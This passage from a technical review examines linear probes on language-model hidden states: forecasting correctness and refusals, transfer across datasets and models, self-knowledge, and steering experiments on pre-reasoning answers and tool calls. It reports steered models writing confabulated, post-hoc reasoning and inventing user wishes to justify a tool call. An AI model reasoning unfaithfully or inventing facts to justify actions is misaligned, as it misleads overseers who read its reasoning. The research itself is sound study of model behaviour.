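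Kazei didn't score that rule as a baseline, but did record how often replies generated without steering began with a listed opener. On Qwen, all 30 sampled refusals did, but only 3 of 30 sampled wrong answers did. The rule would have a balanced accuracy of 0.95 on this small sample, compared with 0.874 for the probe on all 549 refusals and wrong answers. So Qwen's hidden state may well be a better predictor than the question's text, but no better than the first token of the reply.

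The rule works less well on the other two models. Gemma began 16 of 30 refusals and 4 of 30 wrong answers with a listed opener, which gives the rule a balanced accuracy of 70%. Gemma's probe is clearly better, with 83.9% accuracy on nearly balanced classes. Llama began all 15 refusals and all 12 wrong answers with a listed opener, so the rule can't separate them. This happens because a reply that starts "I'm not aware of" can still give an answer.

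## Do the probes carry over to new data and other models?

A probe that relies on shortcuts in its training data, such as which topics the model is weak on, can fail on other kinds of questions. Researchers check for this by testing the probe on such questions without retraining it. Probes trained on trivia often rank other factual questions well, but most do little better than chance on math word problems, and a cutoff chosen on one dataset often fails on another. Using probes across models also raises the question of whether a model's hidden state contains information about its own chances of success that another model's hidden state lacks.

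### From trivia to other facts

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their difference-of-means direction on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. Three ask for facts: the country a city is in, the year a notable person was born, and the country that won an Olympic event. The fourth consists of sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and the fifth is GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The table shows the range of AUROC across six models. The text predictor is a logistic regression that takes an embedding of the question as input and was also trained on TriviaQA.

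| Test data | Hidden-state direction | Text predictor | Stated confidence | Models for which the direction did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 | 6 of 6 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 | 6 of 6 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 | 5 of 6 |
| Sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 | 5 of 6 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 2 of 6 |

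Outside GSM8K, the direction did worse in only two of 24 comparisons. The text predictor did better for Qwen 2.5 7B on medals (0.622 against 0.586), and Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence did better on sums (0.913 against 0.835). Stated confidence also did better than the direction for both Llama models on GSM8K, though only by 0.006 for the smaller model.

On TriviaQA, the text predictor usually did better than the hidden-state probe. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the text predictor relied on patterns that hold only for trivia, while the hidden state contains a more general signal. That is plausible, but the two methods also use different classifiers. For all six models, boosted trees on the same text embeddings did better than logistic regression on TriviaQA but worse on birth years. The more flexible classifier evidently learned more of the trivia set's peculiarities. The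 probe's difference-of-means direction is less flexible than either, so some of its advantage on new data may come from the classifier.

AUROC measures only ranking, so it can be high even when the cutoff works poorly on new data. Ministral 8B's direction ranked city questions well, with an AUROC of 0.840, but with the cutoff chosen on TriviaQA its accuracy was 0.500, no better than guessing. A direction and cutoff trained on city questions reached an accuracy of 0.774. Averaged over the six models, accuracy on cities was 0.62 with trivia training and 0.78 with city training. One likely reason is that the city questions all have nearly the same wording, which could raise or lower their scores by a similar amount. The ranking would stay the same, but most of the scores could end up on one side of the old cutoff.

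### One correctness direction or several

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a separate direction on each dataset. The directions from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, except those for cities and birth years, which were also closer to the TriviaQA direction. The researchers suggest that some directions capture cues specific to their dataset instead of correctness.

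Two random vectors with 4,096 components are typically almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. But nearly orthogonal directions can still share a useful signal. Suppose two directions, each from a different dataset, have a shared part of length 1 and a dataset-specific part of length 3, with all these parts at right angles. Their cosine similarity is only 1/10. The shared part could still let each direction rank the questions in the other dataset, as long as the states in that dataset vary little along the direction's dataset-specific part.

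Good transfer from TriviaQA doesn't prove that there is a single direction either. Suppose the direction (1, 0) predicts success on cities, (0, 1) predicts success on medals, and a trivia set contains both kinds of question. The direction learned from the trivia set would be close to (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. It could predict success on both moderately well even though the cities and medals directions are orthogonal. This would fit the finding that TriviaQA, the most varied dataset, gave the direction that transferred best overall. To distinguish the two explanations, one could remove the cities direction from the hidden states and check whether the trivia direction still predicts success on medals as well as before.

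Llama 3.3 70B's directions worked across more pairs of datasets than any other model's. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models represent correctness more consistently. But it was the only model of that size tested, and its score on birth years was the second lowest of the six models.

### Sums but not word problems

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the failure on GSM8K occurs because models represent factual and arithmetic correctness separately. Their results on sums are evidence against this, because the trivia direction reached 0.78 to 0.86 on purely arithmetic questions.

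Picking the best layer for GSM8K after the fact raised the trivia-trained direction's AUROC only to between 0.55 and 0.68, so a poor choice of layer isn't the main reason for the weak transfer either. Word problems are also harder to predict in general. A direction trained on GSM8K itself had an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.67, compared with 0.83 to 0.96 for one trained and tested on sums. The trivia-trained direction and its cutoff missed even this modest signal, with an accuracy of almost exactly 0.50 on GSM8K for every model.

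A better explanation may be that the arithmetic problems vary much more in difficulty. They range from 5 plus 2 to 531 times 955, while grade-school word problems look fairly alike. The examples in the GSM8K prompts also showed only final answers, which pushed the models to solve multi-step problems without writing out the steps, and they solved 11 to 44% of them. The arithmetic experiments in an earlier section showed that the result of a multi-step calculation is hard to read from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

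The trivia direction may also depend on how familiar the model is with the names in a question. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, then trained probes on the resulting hidden states to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. On TriviaQA, the probes kept 75% of the original above-chance AUROC. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school word problems, AUROC fell to about 0.49, so phrases such as "savings account" are evidently of little use in predicting whether a model will solve a problem.

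Arithmetic problems contain no names, so familiarity with names can't explain why the trivia direction works on them. But familiarity with numbers could, since "5 plus 2" must be far more common in training text than "531 times 955". Testing the direction on problems with the same operation and number of digits would show whether it does more than separate easy problems from hard ones.

### Three small models and three datasets

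Kazei tested whether correctness probes transfer between ConfabQA, PopQA and TriviaQA. For each of three small models, he trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two, which gives six transfers per model. He kept the probe's weights, cutoff and scaling fixed. The table gives the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always predicting the test set's more common outcome, in percentage points.

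| Model | Same dataset | Other datasets | Share kept | Transfers above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 | +15.2 | 81% | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 | −7.0 | −54% | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 | −1.2 | −14% | 3 of 6 |

Gemma's average is negative because of two transfers to PopQA, which had accuracies of 38.3% and 46.8%, while a constant guess would be right 80.2% of the time. This may be the same cutoff problem that Ministral had on cities. Gemma gets most PopQA questions wrong, so a probe trained on data with more correct answers could predict success far too often while still ranking the questions well. AUROC scores for these transfers would show whether that happened.

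Llama's 81% may overstate how well its probes carry over to new data. Its probes from PopQA and TriviaQA were both about 94% accurate on ConfabQA, and these two transfers account for about half of the total gain from its five successful transfers. But Llama answered 80.7% of ConfabQA's questions about earlier facts correctly and only 0.2% of those about events after its cutoff, so a forecast based only on the date would be right about 93% of the time. Llama also refused nearly all the later questions, so a probe that detects an upcoming refusal would do about as well. Kazei reports tests that exclude refusals only within PopQA and within TriviaQA, not for ConfabQA or any of the transfers.

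Kazei suspects that the difference again comes from Llama's training to refuse questions it tends to get wrong, a stage that the technical reports for Qwen3 and Gemma don't describe. That training might have given Llama a more general signal of whether it can answer. His control for model size, Qwen3-4B, doesn't test this, because he measured only its margin over text baselines on PopQA and not its transfer to other datasets. Transfer also doesn't always fail in the Qwen family. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' direction for Qwen 2.5 7B reached an AUROC of 0.842 on cities and 0.800 on birth years, although they didn't measure accuracy. Training one base model with and without the refusal stage would be a much better test of Kazei's explanation.

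### Moving to another model

The simplest way to cover a new model is to collect its answers and fit a new probe. This has worked for many models, and for trivia a few hundred labeled questions are enough. These results show that the method carries over, but each model still has its own probe.

A researcher can't simply copy a probe's weights to another model. The hidden states may have different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the same component can mean different things in the two models. One possible solution is to run both models on the same prompts and fit a matrix M that converts model A's state h into an approximation of model B's. Applying B's probe weights w to the converted state gives

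w · (Mh) = (Mᵀw) · h

The right-hand side is a linear probe on A's state, so a linear conversion can't do better than the best linear probe on A. It could reduce the labels needed, though, if both models represent success in similar ways.

A researcher can instead run model B on the question and train a probe on B's hidden states to predict whether model A will answer correctly. This is useful when A's states are unavailable, as with most commercial models. It also provides a test of self-knowledge.

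### Does a model have privileged knowledge of itself?

A model has privileged knowledge if its internal state contains information about its own behavior that an outside observer can't get. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that such a model should predict its own state better than another model given the same external information. For probes, that information is the question the model is asked. As in Ji and colleagues' test on hallucinations, if model B's states predict model A's success about as well as A's own states do, the signal is probably common to both.

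Ashuach and colleagues ran this test on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They trained logistic regression on the hidden state at the question's last token, taken either from the model itself or from another model. The table shows the AUROC from the model's own states minus the AUROC from the best other model's states, each at its best layer. A positive number means the model's own states gave the higher AUROC.

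| Dataset | All questions | Only questions where the models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Mintaka (facts) | −0.011 to +0.011 | +0.005 to +0.065 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | −0.007 to +0.031 | +0.012 to +0.081 |
| HotpotQA (facts, no passage) | −0.012 to +0.024 | +0.031 to +0.045 |
| MATH (competition problems) | −0.016 to +0.004 | −0.007 to +0.011 |
| GSM1K (word problems) | −0.029 to −0.009 | −0.145 to +0.015 |

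On the full datasets, only Gemma 2 9B's own states had a consistent advantage on factual questions. But Gemma's states were usually also the best at predicting other models' success, so they may just represent difficulty better.

Ashuach and colleagues argue that any privileged knowledge is hard to detect on the full datasets because two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. A probe that predicts one model's success will therefore usually be right about the other too. So they still trained the probes on all the data, but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual questions, probes on a model's own states now predicted its success better than probes on the other model's states. This advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from retrieving stored facts.

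The advantage is small, however. The published differences and percentages imply that the model's own states had an AUROC of only about 0.53 to 0.61 on these questions, even at the best layer. The test is also somewhat unfair to B. B's state may partly reflect what B has stored, which helps predict A when the two models agree but leads to the wrong prediction when they disagree. A gap therefore suggests that at least one of the models has private information, but it can overstate how much A's state adds. Comparing against an embedding model avoids this problem, because an embedding model doesn't answer questions. The models' own states did slightly better than an embedding model on factual questions and no better on mathematics.

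Ashuach and colleagues conclude that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can detect. Another possibility is that the private information doesn't exist yet at the end of the prompt. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens of working for each math problem but only 32 for a factual answer. The large negative numbers for GSM1K are imprecise because each pair of the three smaller models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems.

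In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found little self-knowledge with a different method. They fine-tuned whole models to predict success on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from the question alone. The table gives AUROC.

| Model that predicts | Success of Qwen2.5-72B | Success of Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

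Qwen has an advantage of 0.031 at predicting itself, and Llama has a disadvantage of 0.006. Averaging the two cancels out any difference in how well the models predict overall and leaves a self-advantage of about 0.013. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B gives 0.009. These differences could easily be chance. They also don't conflict with the small effect Ashuach and colleagues found, because Xiao and colleagues didn't test the disagreements separately.

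They also trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models to make a general predictor. On Phi-3-mini, which wasn't among the eight, it had an AUROC of 0.876, higher than the 0.853 of a predictor trained on Phi's own record. The general predictor received the finished answer as well as the question, so it could partly check whether the answer was right. When the predictors received only the question, training on several models instead of one improved accuracy by about 2 percentage points. That smaller gain still suggests many questions are hard for all these models.

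Studies of what models write about themselves also disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how their own behavior would change under different prompts, and neither predicted its own behavior better than the other model did after training on the same data. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behavior more than explanations from other models that had given the same answers. Neither study tested probes, and an explanation can help predict behavior for reasons unrelated to a signal at the last prompt token.

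### Choosing the training data

Someone who wants a probe to work on varied questions should train it on every kind of task it will face, because training on trivia alone won't prepare it for word problems. The best evidence for mixing datasets comes from Xiao and colleagues, whose general predictor improved slightly when they trained it on MMLU and TriviaQA together. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC rose from 0.890 to 0.898 on MMLU and from 0.905 to 0.910 on TriviaQA. These predictors also received the answers, so the gain could be different for a probe that sees only the prompt.

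Labeling a small sample from the new data to reset the cutoff or probabilities is also worthwhile, even if the probe already ranks the questions well. Xiao and colleagues' predictor trained on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.896 on TriviaQA, about the same as one trained on TriviaQA. But its calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data (about 700 examples) reduced the error to 0.031.

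The test data should include whole datasets that were not used in training, just as tests of jailbreak probes should include unseen attacks. Labels from other models can help when a new model has few of its own, especially for mathematics, where a model's own states have shown no clear advantage. For obscure facts, collecting labels from the model itself makes more sense, because its successes and failures are most likely to differ from those of other models on such questions.

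## Does a correct forecast show that the model has already decided?

A correct forecast doesn't show that the model has already decided. Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines every token of the reply, so anyone with a second copy of the model could forecast the reply perfectly by running it. That would be true even if the model did all the important computation while writing the reply. Similarly, two long numbers typed into a calculator determine their product, but the calculator doesn't have the product until it multiplies them.

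Sampling changes this only a little, because the prompt still determines the probability of each outcome. An outcome with a probability near 1 is easy to forecast, whatever makes it so likely. For example, success on Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic problems was easy to forecast even when a probe couldn't read the answer.

### Four claims behind the word "decided"

Someone who says that a model has already decided may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own test.

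| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The outcome is predictable from the prompt | Some predictor beats a constant guess on held-out prompts |
| The outcome is linearly readable from the hidden state | A linear probe succeeds on held-out prompts, and does better than predictors that use only the text |
| What the probe reads causes the outcome | Changing that part of the state, where the probe read it, changes the outcome, and random changes of the same size don't |
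| Later tokens would not change the outcome | The outcome stays the same when the model samples other continuations, or continues from text that points the other way |

Commitment here means the fourth claim, which can be false even when the first three are true. For example, changing the hidden state might alter the first word of a reply, but the ending might still depend on the words after that one.

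One of its tests samples other continuations to check whether the outcome depends on wording that the model might itself have chosen. The other is more severe, because it supplies contrary reasoning that the model would rarely write and checks whether the outcome stays the same.

Resampling is also better at disproving commitment than at proving it. If half the samples end in refusal and half in compliance, the prompt didn't fix the outcome. But if ten samples all end in the same answer, the model may have had that answer from the start, or it may have worked it out separately each time. Making the model answer without reasoning first helps to tell these cases apart.

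### Yes-or-no answers before the chain of thought

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* that chat models often settle on an answer before reasoning. They tested two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible.

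Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the hidden state at the final colon. It used the difference between the mean hidden states for prompts that led to "yes" and prompts that led to "no", computed from 500 questions and tested on another 500. The researchers randomized whether A or B meant "yes", so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

They also tested whether the models' answers depended on the reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 correct replies and replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a version that GPT-5 had edited slightly to imply the wrong answer. The table gives ranges over the five models, except for the accuracy gain, which is an average.

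| Task | Probe AUROC | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social judgments | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The near-perfect scores on anachronisms and social judgments are hard to attribute to probes that detected only the correct answer, because the labels were the models' own answers. Gemma 2 2B got 77.2% of the anachronism questions right, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would have had an AUROC of about 0.77 if the errors fell evenly on both answers. The probe's AUROC was 0.997, so it must have predicted most of the errors too.

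The models sampled their replies at a temperature of 0.7, so the ceiling on forecasts of sampled answers also applies. Suppose a share u of the prompts were coin flips between "yes" and "no", and the model always gave the same answer to each of the others. If both answers were equally common, the best possible AUROC would be 1 − u²/2. With an AUROC of 0.997, at most about 8% of the prompts could then be coin flips. For most anachronism questions, the particular chain of thought the model sampled can hardly have affected its answer.

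Cox and colleagues don't compare the probe with a text-only predictor, so some of this signal may be detectable from the wording alone. One of their questions describes a soldier speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima, and a text classifier could easily learn to flag such a sentence.

They say the probes scored lower on logical deduction because the models work out those answers during the chain of thought. Their data support this only in part. Reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions, where the probes did much better. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning on logical deduction, the largest gain in the study, yet its probe had the highest AUROC of the five models on that task. Qwen 2.5 3B's probe scored only 0.690, but removing the reasoning changed none of the model's 50 correct logic answers, so it could evidently give those answers without the reasoning.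 A weak probe score therefore doesn't show that the model had yet to decide on its answer.

### Steering the answers

To test whether the direction also causes the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the models by adding multiples of it to the hidden states. They tried to turn correct "yes" answers into "no" and the reverse. As a control, they used random vectors of the same length at right angles to that direction.

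For every model and task, the probe's direction flipped more answers than the random vectors did. Strong random vectors flipped about half the answers, as one would expect if they reduced the model to guessing. The gap was widest for the two largest models, mainly because random vectors affected them less.

The reasoning in the flipped replies often changed to fit the new answer. In one case the model wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and then accepted an implausible statement about him. In other replies the premises stayed true but the conclusion contradicted them. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand and then rejected the statement that they were.

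Cox and colleagues call these two patterns confabulation and non-entailment. In a random sample of 200 classified replies, a judge model labeled 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. It found both a false premise and an unsupported conclusion in 108, making this the most common result. These incoherent replies became more frequent as the steering got stronger, so part of the effect is probably general damage.

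A more basic difficulty is that the probe read the state at the colon, but the researchers added the vector at every token after the prompt, including those where the model wrote its answer. The experiment shows that the direction can influence the answer while the model writes, but not that the state at the colon influenced it in ordinary replies.

Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the steering alters an earlier decision. They argue against two other explanations. If steering only damaged the models' reasoning, random vectors should work just as well, and the models wouldn't produce false premises that fit the new answer so well. This argument is persuasive for the coherent replies. If steering worked only by changing the written reasoning, the conclusion shouldn't contradict the premises. This is also a fair point, but they concede that a vector that directly favored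 "yes" at the answer token would produce the same contradictions. They suggest switching off the steering before the final answer phrase, which would test that possibility.

The misleading, edited chains of thought are stronger evidence against the claim that the model has already decided. For Qwen 2.5 7B on anachronisms, the probe's AUROC rounded to 1.000, yet these chains changed 78% of the answers. Cox and colleagues respond by distinguishing whether an answer exists before the reasoning from whether later text can override it. They think the model forms the answer early but holds it "defeasibly".

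The distinction is reasonable, and the ellipsis test supports the claim that the answer was available early. But an answer that small edits can overturn is not committed in the fourth sense, so the phrase "pre-committed answers" in the paper's subtitle is too strong. However, a model rarely writes such misleading reasoning for itself. When the models wrote their own reasoning about anachronisms, their final answer nearly always matched the early one.

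The evidence is much weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model (one rewarded in training for deliberating before it answers). Its AUROC exceeded 0.9 on anachronisms but was considerably lower than the other models' on the remaining tasks. Steering had a negligible effect compared with random vectors, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models determine their answers mostly within the chain of thought.

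Another possible explanation is that the steering method doesn't suit GPT-OSS 20B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left it out of their own steering experiments in *Therefore I am. I Think* because they thought this design called for a different technique.

### One push at the last prompt token

Kazei took a direction that separates Qwen3-1.7B's refusals from its wrong answers on questions about events after its training cutoff. He added it once to the last layer's output at the last prompt token, the position where the probe reads, and then let the model write the reply normally. The table shows the results for 30 questions of each kind. The size of this push is a multiple of the hidden state's average length, and negative pushes point away from refusal.

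| Reply without a push | Result | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Opens with refusal wording | 0% | 3% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong answer | Becomes a refusal | 10% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal | Remains a refusal | 17% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Becomes a wrong answer | 77% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
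| Correct answer | Remains correct | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |

A large enough push made almost every reply open with typical refusal wording, usually "As", but only 30% of the wrong answers became refusals. For example, when asked who directed the 2024 film *Emilia Pérez* (Jacques Audiard), the model had originally named Luis Llosa. After the push, its reply began "As of 2024" but still gave a wrong name, Miguel Ángel Martínez.

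Kazei next forced the model to begin with "As" without editing its hidden states. This turned 37% of the wrong answers into refusals, and forcing "No" instead did so for 27%. With 30 questions, neither figure is distinguishable from 30%.

He takes the match as a sign that the push affects the reply only through the first token. It can't work any other way, because the last layer's output affects only the choice of the next token. Once the model has written "As", it continues exactly as it would if someone else had supplied the word. The experiment shows that the direction can cause a refusal opening, but it can't show that the same state had already determined the rest of the reply.

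The replies after the push still help show how committed the model was, because everything else it had computed from the prompt stayed the same. When a push removed the usual opening, most refusals turned into wrong answers. Changing the first token was therefore usually enough to undo a refusal, even though a probe could forecast refusals well. Wrong answers were harder to change, since most of them persisted after a refusal opening.

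The controls support the results from the smaller pushes. A push of −0.3 along the real direction left 12 of the 30 refusals intact, while the same push along three random directions and one from a probe trained on shuffled labels left at least 29. At −1.2, one of the random directions turned 16 refusals into wrong answers, so a push that large can change the model's behavior by its size alone. Pushing along a direction for correctness had no comparable effect, much like Roy and colleagues' failed attempt to correct wrong answers.

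Kazei's comparisons also show that directions that predict refusals about equally well can differ greatly in how well they cause them. He trained a second probe on the last layer's output before normalization, and it separated refusals from wrong answers about as accurately as the original (88.9% against 89.4%). But a push of 0.9 along the second probe's direction produced a refusal opening for only 41% of held-out questions that had received wrong answers, compared with 92% for the original. He also optimized a vector directly for producing refusal openings. At a push of 0.21, it produced them for 97% of these questions, compared with 29% for the original direction. The cosine similarity between the optimized vector and the original direction was only 0.22.

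Kazei pushed Gemma 2 2B's hidden state at layer 19, before the last layer, so later layers and tokens could use the changed state. This makes it a better test of whether the state can carry a decision forward. Pushes of 0.31 and 0.92 turned 30% and 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 20% for two random directions. A push of about six times the state's length turned 87% into refusals, but an equally large push in the opposite direction also turned 40% into refusals, so some of the effect comes from the size of the push. The smaller reverse pushes left 26 to 30 of Gemma's 30 refusals unchanged. Gemma's refusals may be more settled than Qwen's, although pushes at different layers aren't directly comparable.

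The results from Llama 3.2 3B add little. The model gave only 12 wrong answers, and the largest pushes, about eight times the length of its hidden states, produced refusals in both directions.

### Whether to call a tool

A reasoning model with access to tools has to choose between calling one, such as a weather lookup, and replying in text. Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether a probe can forecast this choice before the reasoning starts, using Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Before reasoning, the probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for all four pairings of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three. AUROC was lower about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then rose close to 1 by the end.

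These scores have no text baseline, and the wording of the requests may account for a good part of them. Some When2Call requests can come with an empty list of tools, so there is nothing to call. The BFCL test combines a collection in which no tool fits the request with a collection in which a tool does fit, so a probe could score well by telling the two collections apart.

The forecasts from before and after the reasoning agreed in over 80% of cases. Esakkiraja and colleagues take this as evidence of an early decision, but the forecasts differed in a sizable minority of cases, and the later one matched the model's action almost perfectly. Some of those differences must be errors by the early probe. Others may be cases where the reasoning changed what the model was going to do, and the agreement rate doesn't show how many there are of each.

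They then steered the models along the difference of means computed from the states before the reasoning. At the highest strengths, this changed the action in 11 to 79% of 100 held-out requests, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the steering encouraged or discouraged a tool call. A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no actions. When a user asked to "play baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, Qwen3-4B explained without steering that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned in favor of setting the volume to 100 and did so. Two judge models found invented facts, settings or user wishes in most of the When2Call replies where steering had made Qwen call a tool.

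Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought can serve to justify a choice the model has already made. But they steered the model during both prefill and generation, so their experiment has the same weakness as Cox and colleagues'. Their result shows that models produce reasons for an action when constantly steered toward it, but not whether they do so without steering.

One comparison in the same paper suggests that the reasoning affects the action. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned than when it acted directly. On When2Call, steering toward a tool call succeeded in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. If the reasoning only justified a decision already made, it's not obvious why it would make the model so much easier to steer. The steering vector may work partly by changing the reasoning, which then changes the action. But the vector also acts on more tokens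 when the reply is longer, which could produce the same difference.

*Why2Speak* (2026) includes a text baseline, which the tool-call study lacks. It trains models to decide whether to intervene or stay silent. With reasoning off, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text. With reasoning on, the probe stayed near the text baseline through most of the chain of thought and rose to 0.976 only at the end.

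A model that must act at once has to compute its action by the end of the prompt or very soon after, while a model that will reason first only needs to produce the start of its reasoning there. So a decision that can be read from the hidden state at the last prompt token when the model must act at once may not exist yet at that token when the model reasons first.

### Continuing from the same point

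Researchers can also test whether an answer is settled without using a probe. They can stop the model partway through its reasoning and make it answer, or let it continue several times from the same point and compare the final answers.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) combines the two methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers collected 379 points in the model's solutions to math problems where it gave the correct answer if made to answer immediately. They generated four new continuations from each point, and 96.4% ended correctly. At 96 of these points, they also inserted a proposal to redo the solution carefully. With the insertion, 95.8% of continuations ended correctly, compared with 94.8% without it.

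This is good evidence that the outcome was stable, but the model may have either kept its early answer or solved the problem again and got the same result, as a competent solver would. Points where the early answer was wrong would distinguish these explanations better, because careful reworking should correct a wrong answer unless the model simply keeps it. The evidence also comes only from points after some reasoning, so it doesn't show what was settled at the last prompt token.

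Stopping the model repeatedly during its reasoning can suggest a later decision. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) asks for a direct answer at successive points in a chain of thought. It places commitment at the point from which every later direct answer is correct, so an early correct answer doesn't count if a later one is wrong. By this measure, commitment usually came near the end of the reasoning. The direct answers were highly accurate at the prompt, but their accuracy fell during the reasoning before it recovered.

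The two results are compatible because they measure different things. An interrupted model has to answer from an unfinished calculation, and may do worse than it would have before starting or after finishing. A model that continues can complete the calculation, so the dip in accuracy doesn't prove that the final outcome was ever in doubt. It does show that one correct early answer is weak evidence that the outcome was settled.

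*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) tracks the model's own probabilities over a fixed list of possible answers, regardless of which answer is correct. In all its main conditions, the leading answer became stable before the model wrote it. In one test on unfamiliar kinds of task, the model's accuracy was 84.4%, but the answer it had settled on matched its final answer in every reply that met the study's standard for commitment. So the model settled on its own answer even when that answer was wrong. But the study finds the moment of stabilization by looking back from the end of the reply, which shows that the leading answer didn't change afterward but not that different text couldn't have changed it.

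Agents that choose actions may not decide at a single moment. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that an agent's preference for an action sharpens gradually during its reasoning and typically stabilizes well before the reasoning ends.

### A decision or a leaning

"Leaning" describes many of these results better than "decision". A leaning can be strong enough to forecast, and can affect what the model writes, while later text can still change it. People who call these early decisions are right that the hidden state often contains more than a guess based on how the question looks. Han, Kim and Jeon provide some of the best evidence for this from within the reasoning. On 102 MMLU questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, their probe's prediction matched the model's eventual answer at 79.8% of the positions tested and the correct answer at 11.5%. Even before the reasoning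 had referred to any option by letter, the probe's accuracy was 40 points above that of always guessing the most common letter.

So the probe detected something specific to the model's upcoming answer, not just a letter already in the text. But these are knowledge questions, and the probe could use all the preceding reasoning, so the result may not hold for a single state at the end of the prompt.

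Another experiment by the same researchers shows that changing a hidden state can clearly affect what the model writes next but have little effect on its final answer. In their synthetic reasoning task, Qwen3.5-4B names several candidates before it settles on one. Just before it named one candidate, the researchers replaced its hidden state at layer 20 with the state from a point where it was about to name another. The next name changed to the other candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention.

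The replaced state strongly controlled the next name, but the model still reached its usual conclusion. Han, Kim and Jeon treat this result as exploratory, partly because their planned steering test failed its own check. Steering changed none of 400 answers, even when they applied it at the answer itself, so they drew no conclusion from that test. The swap is still useful alongside Kazei's result because in both experiments the researchers could change the next words almost at will, but the final outcome depended heavily on what the model wrote afterward.

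## Can the forecast be used to abstain, route or block requests?

A forecast can be useful even if later text could change the outcome, as long as the forecast is right often enough for the decision it supports. Researchers have used probes to skip written explanations, choose between models and screen for misuse. The reported savings are large, but some are smaller when compared with a simpler alternative. There is much less evidence that probes can be used to decide when a model should look something up.

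### What a forecast costs and saves

The model already computes the hidden state when it processes the prompt, so obtaining it takes no extra computation. A linear probe on a state with 4,096 components takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion for every token. Even *FactCheckmate*, which adds small neural networks to detect and correct hallucinations, increased running time by only about 1.2% on average for three Llama models.

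Skipping a reply saves only the cost of generating it, so the fraction saved depends on the lengths of the prompt and the reply. Lugoloobi and colleagues priced GPT-OSS-20B at $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. At those prices, skipping a 5,000-token reply to a 100-token prompt saves over 99% of the cost, while skipping a 50-token reply to a 5,000-token prompt saves only 4%. But forecasts of correctness tend to be weakest when the model reasons at length, which is when skipping the reply would save the most.

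If the system sends the prompt to a second model, that model has to process it again. The first model's prefill is then extra computation, though not much for short prompts.

### Skipping the explanation

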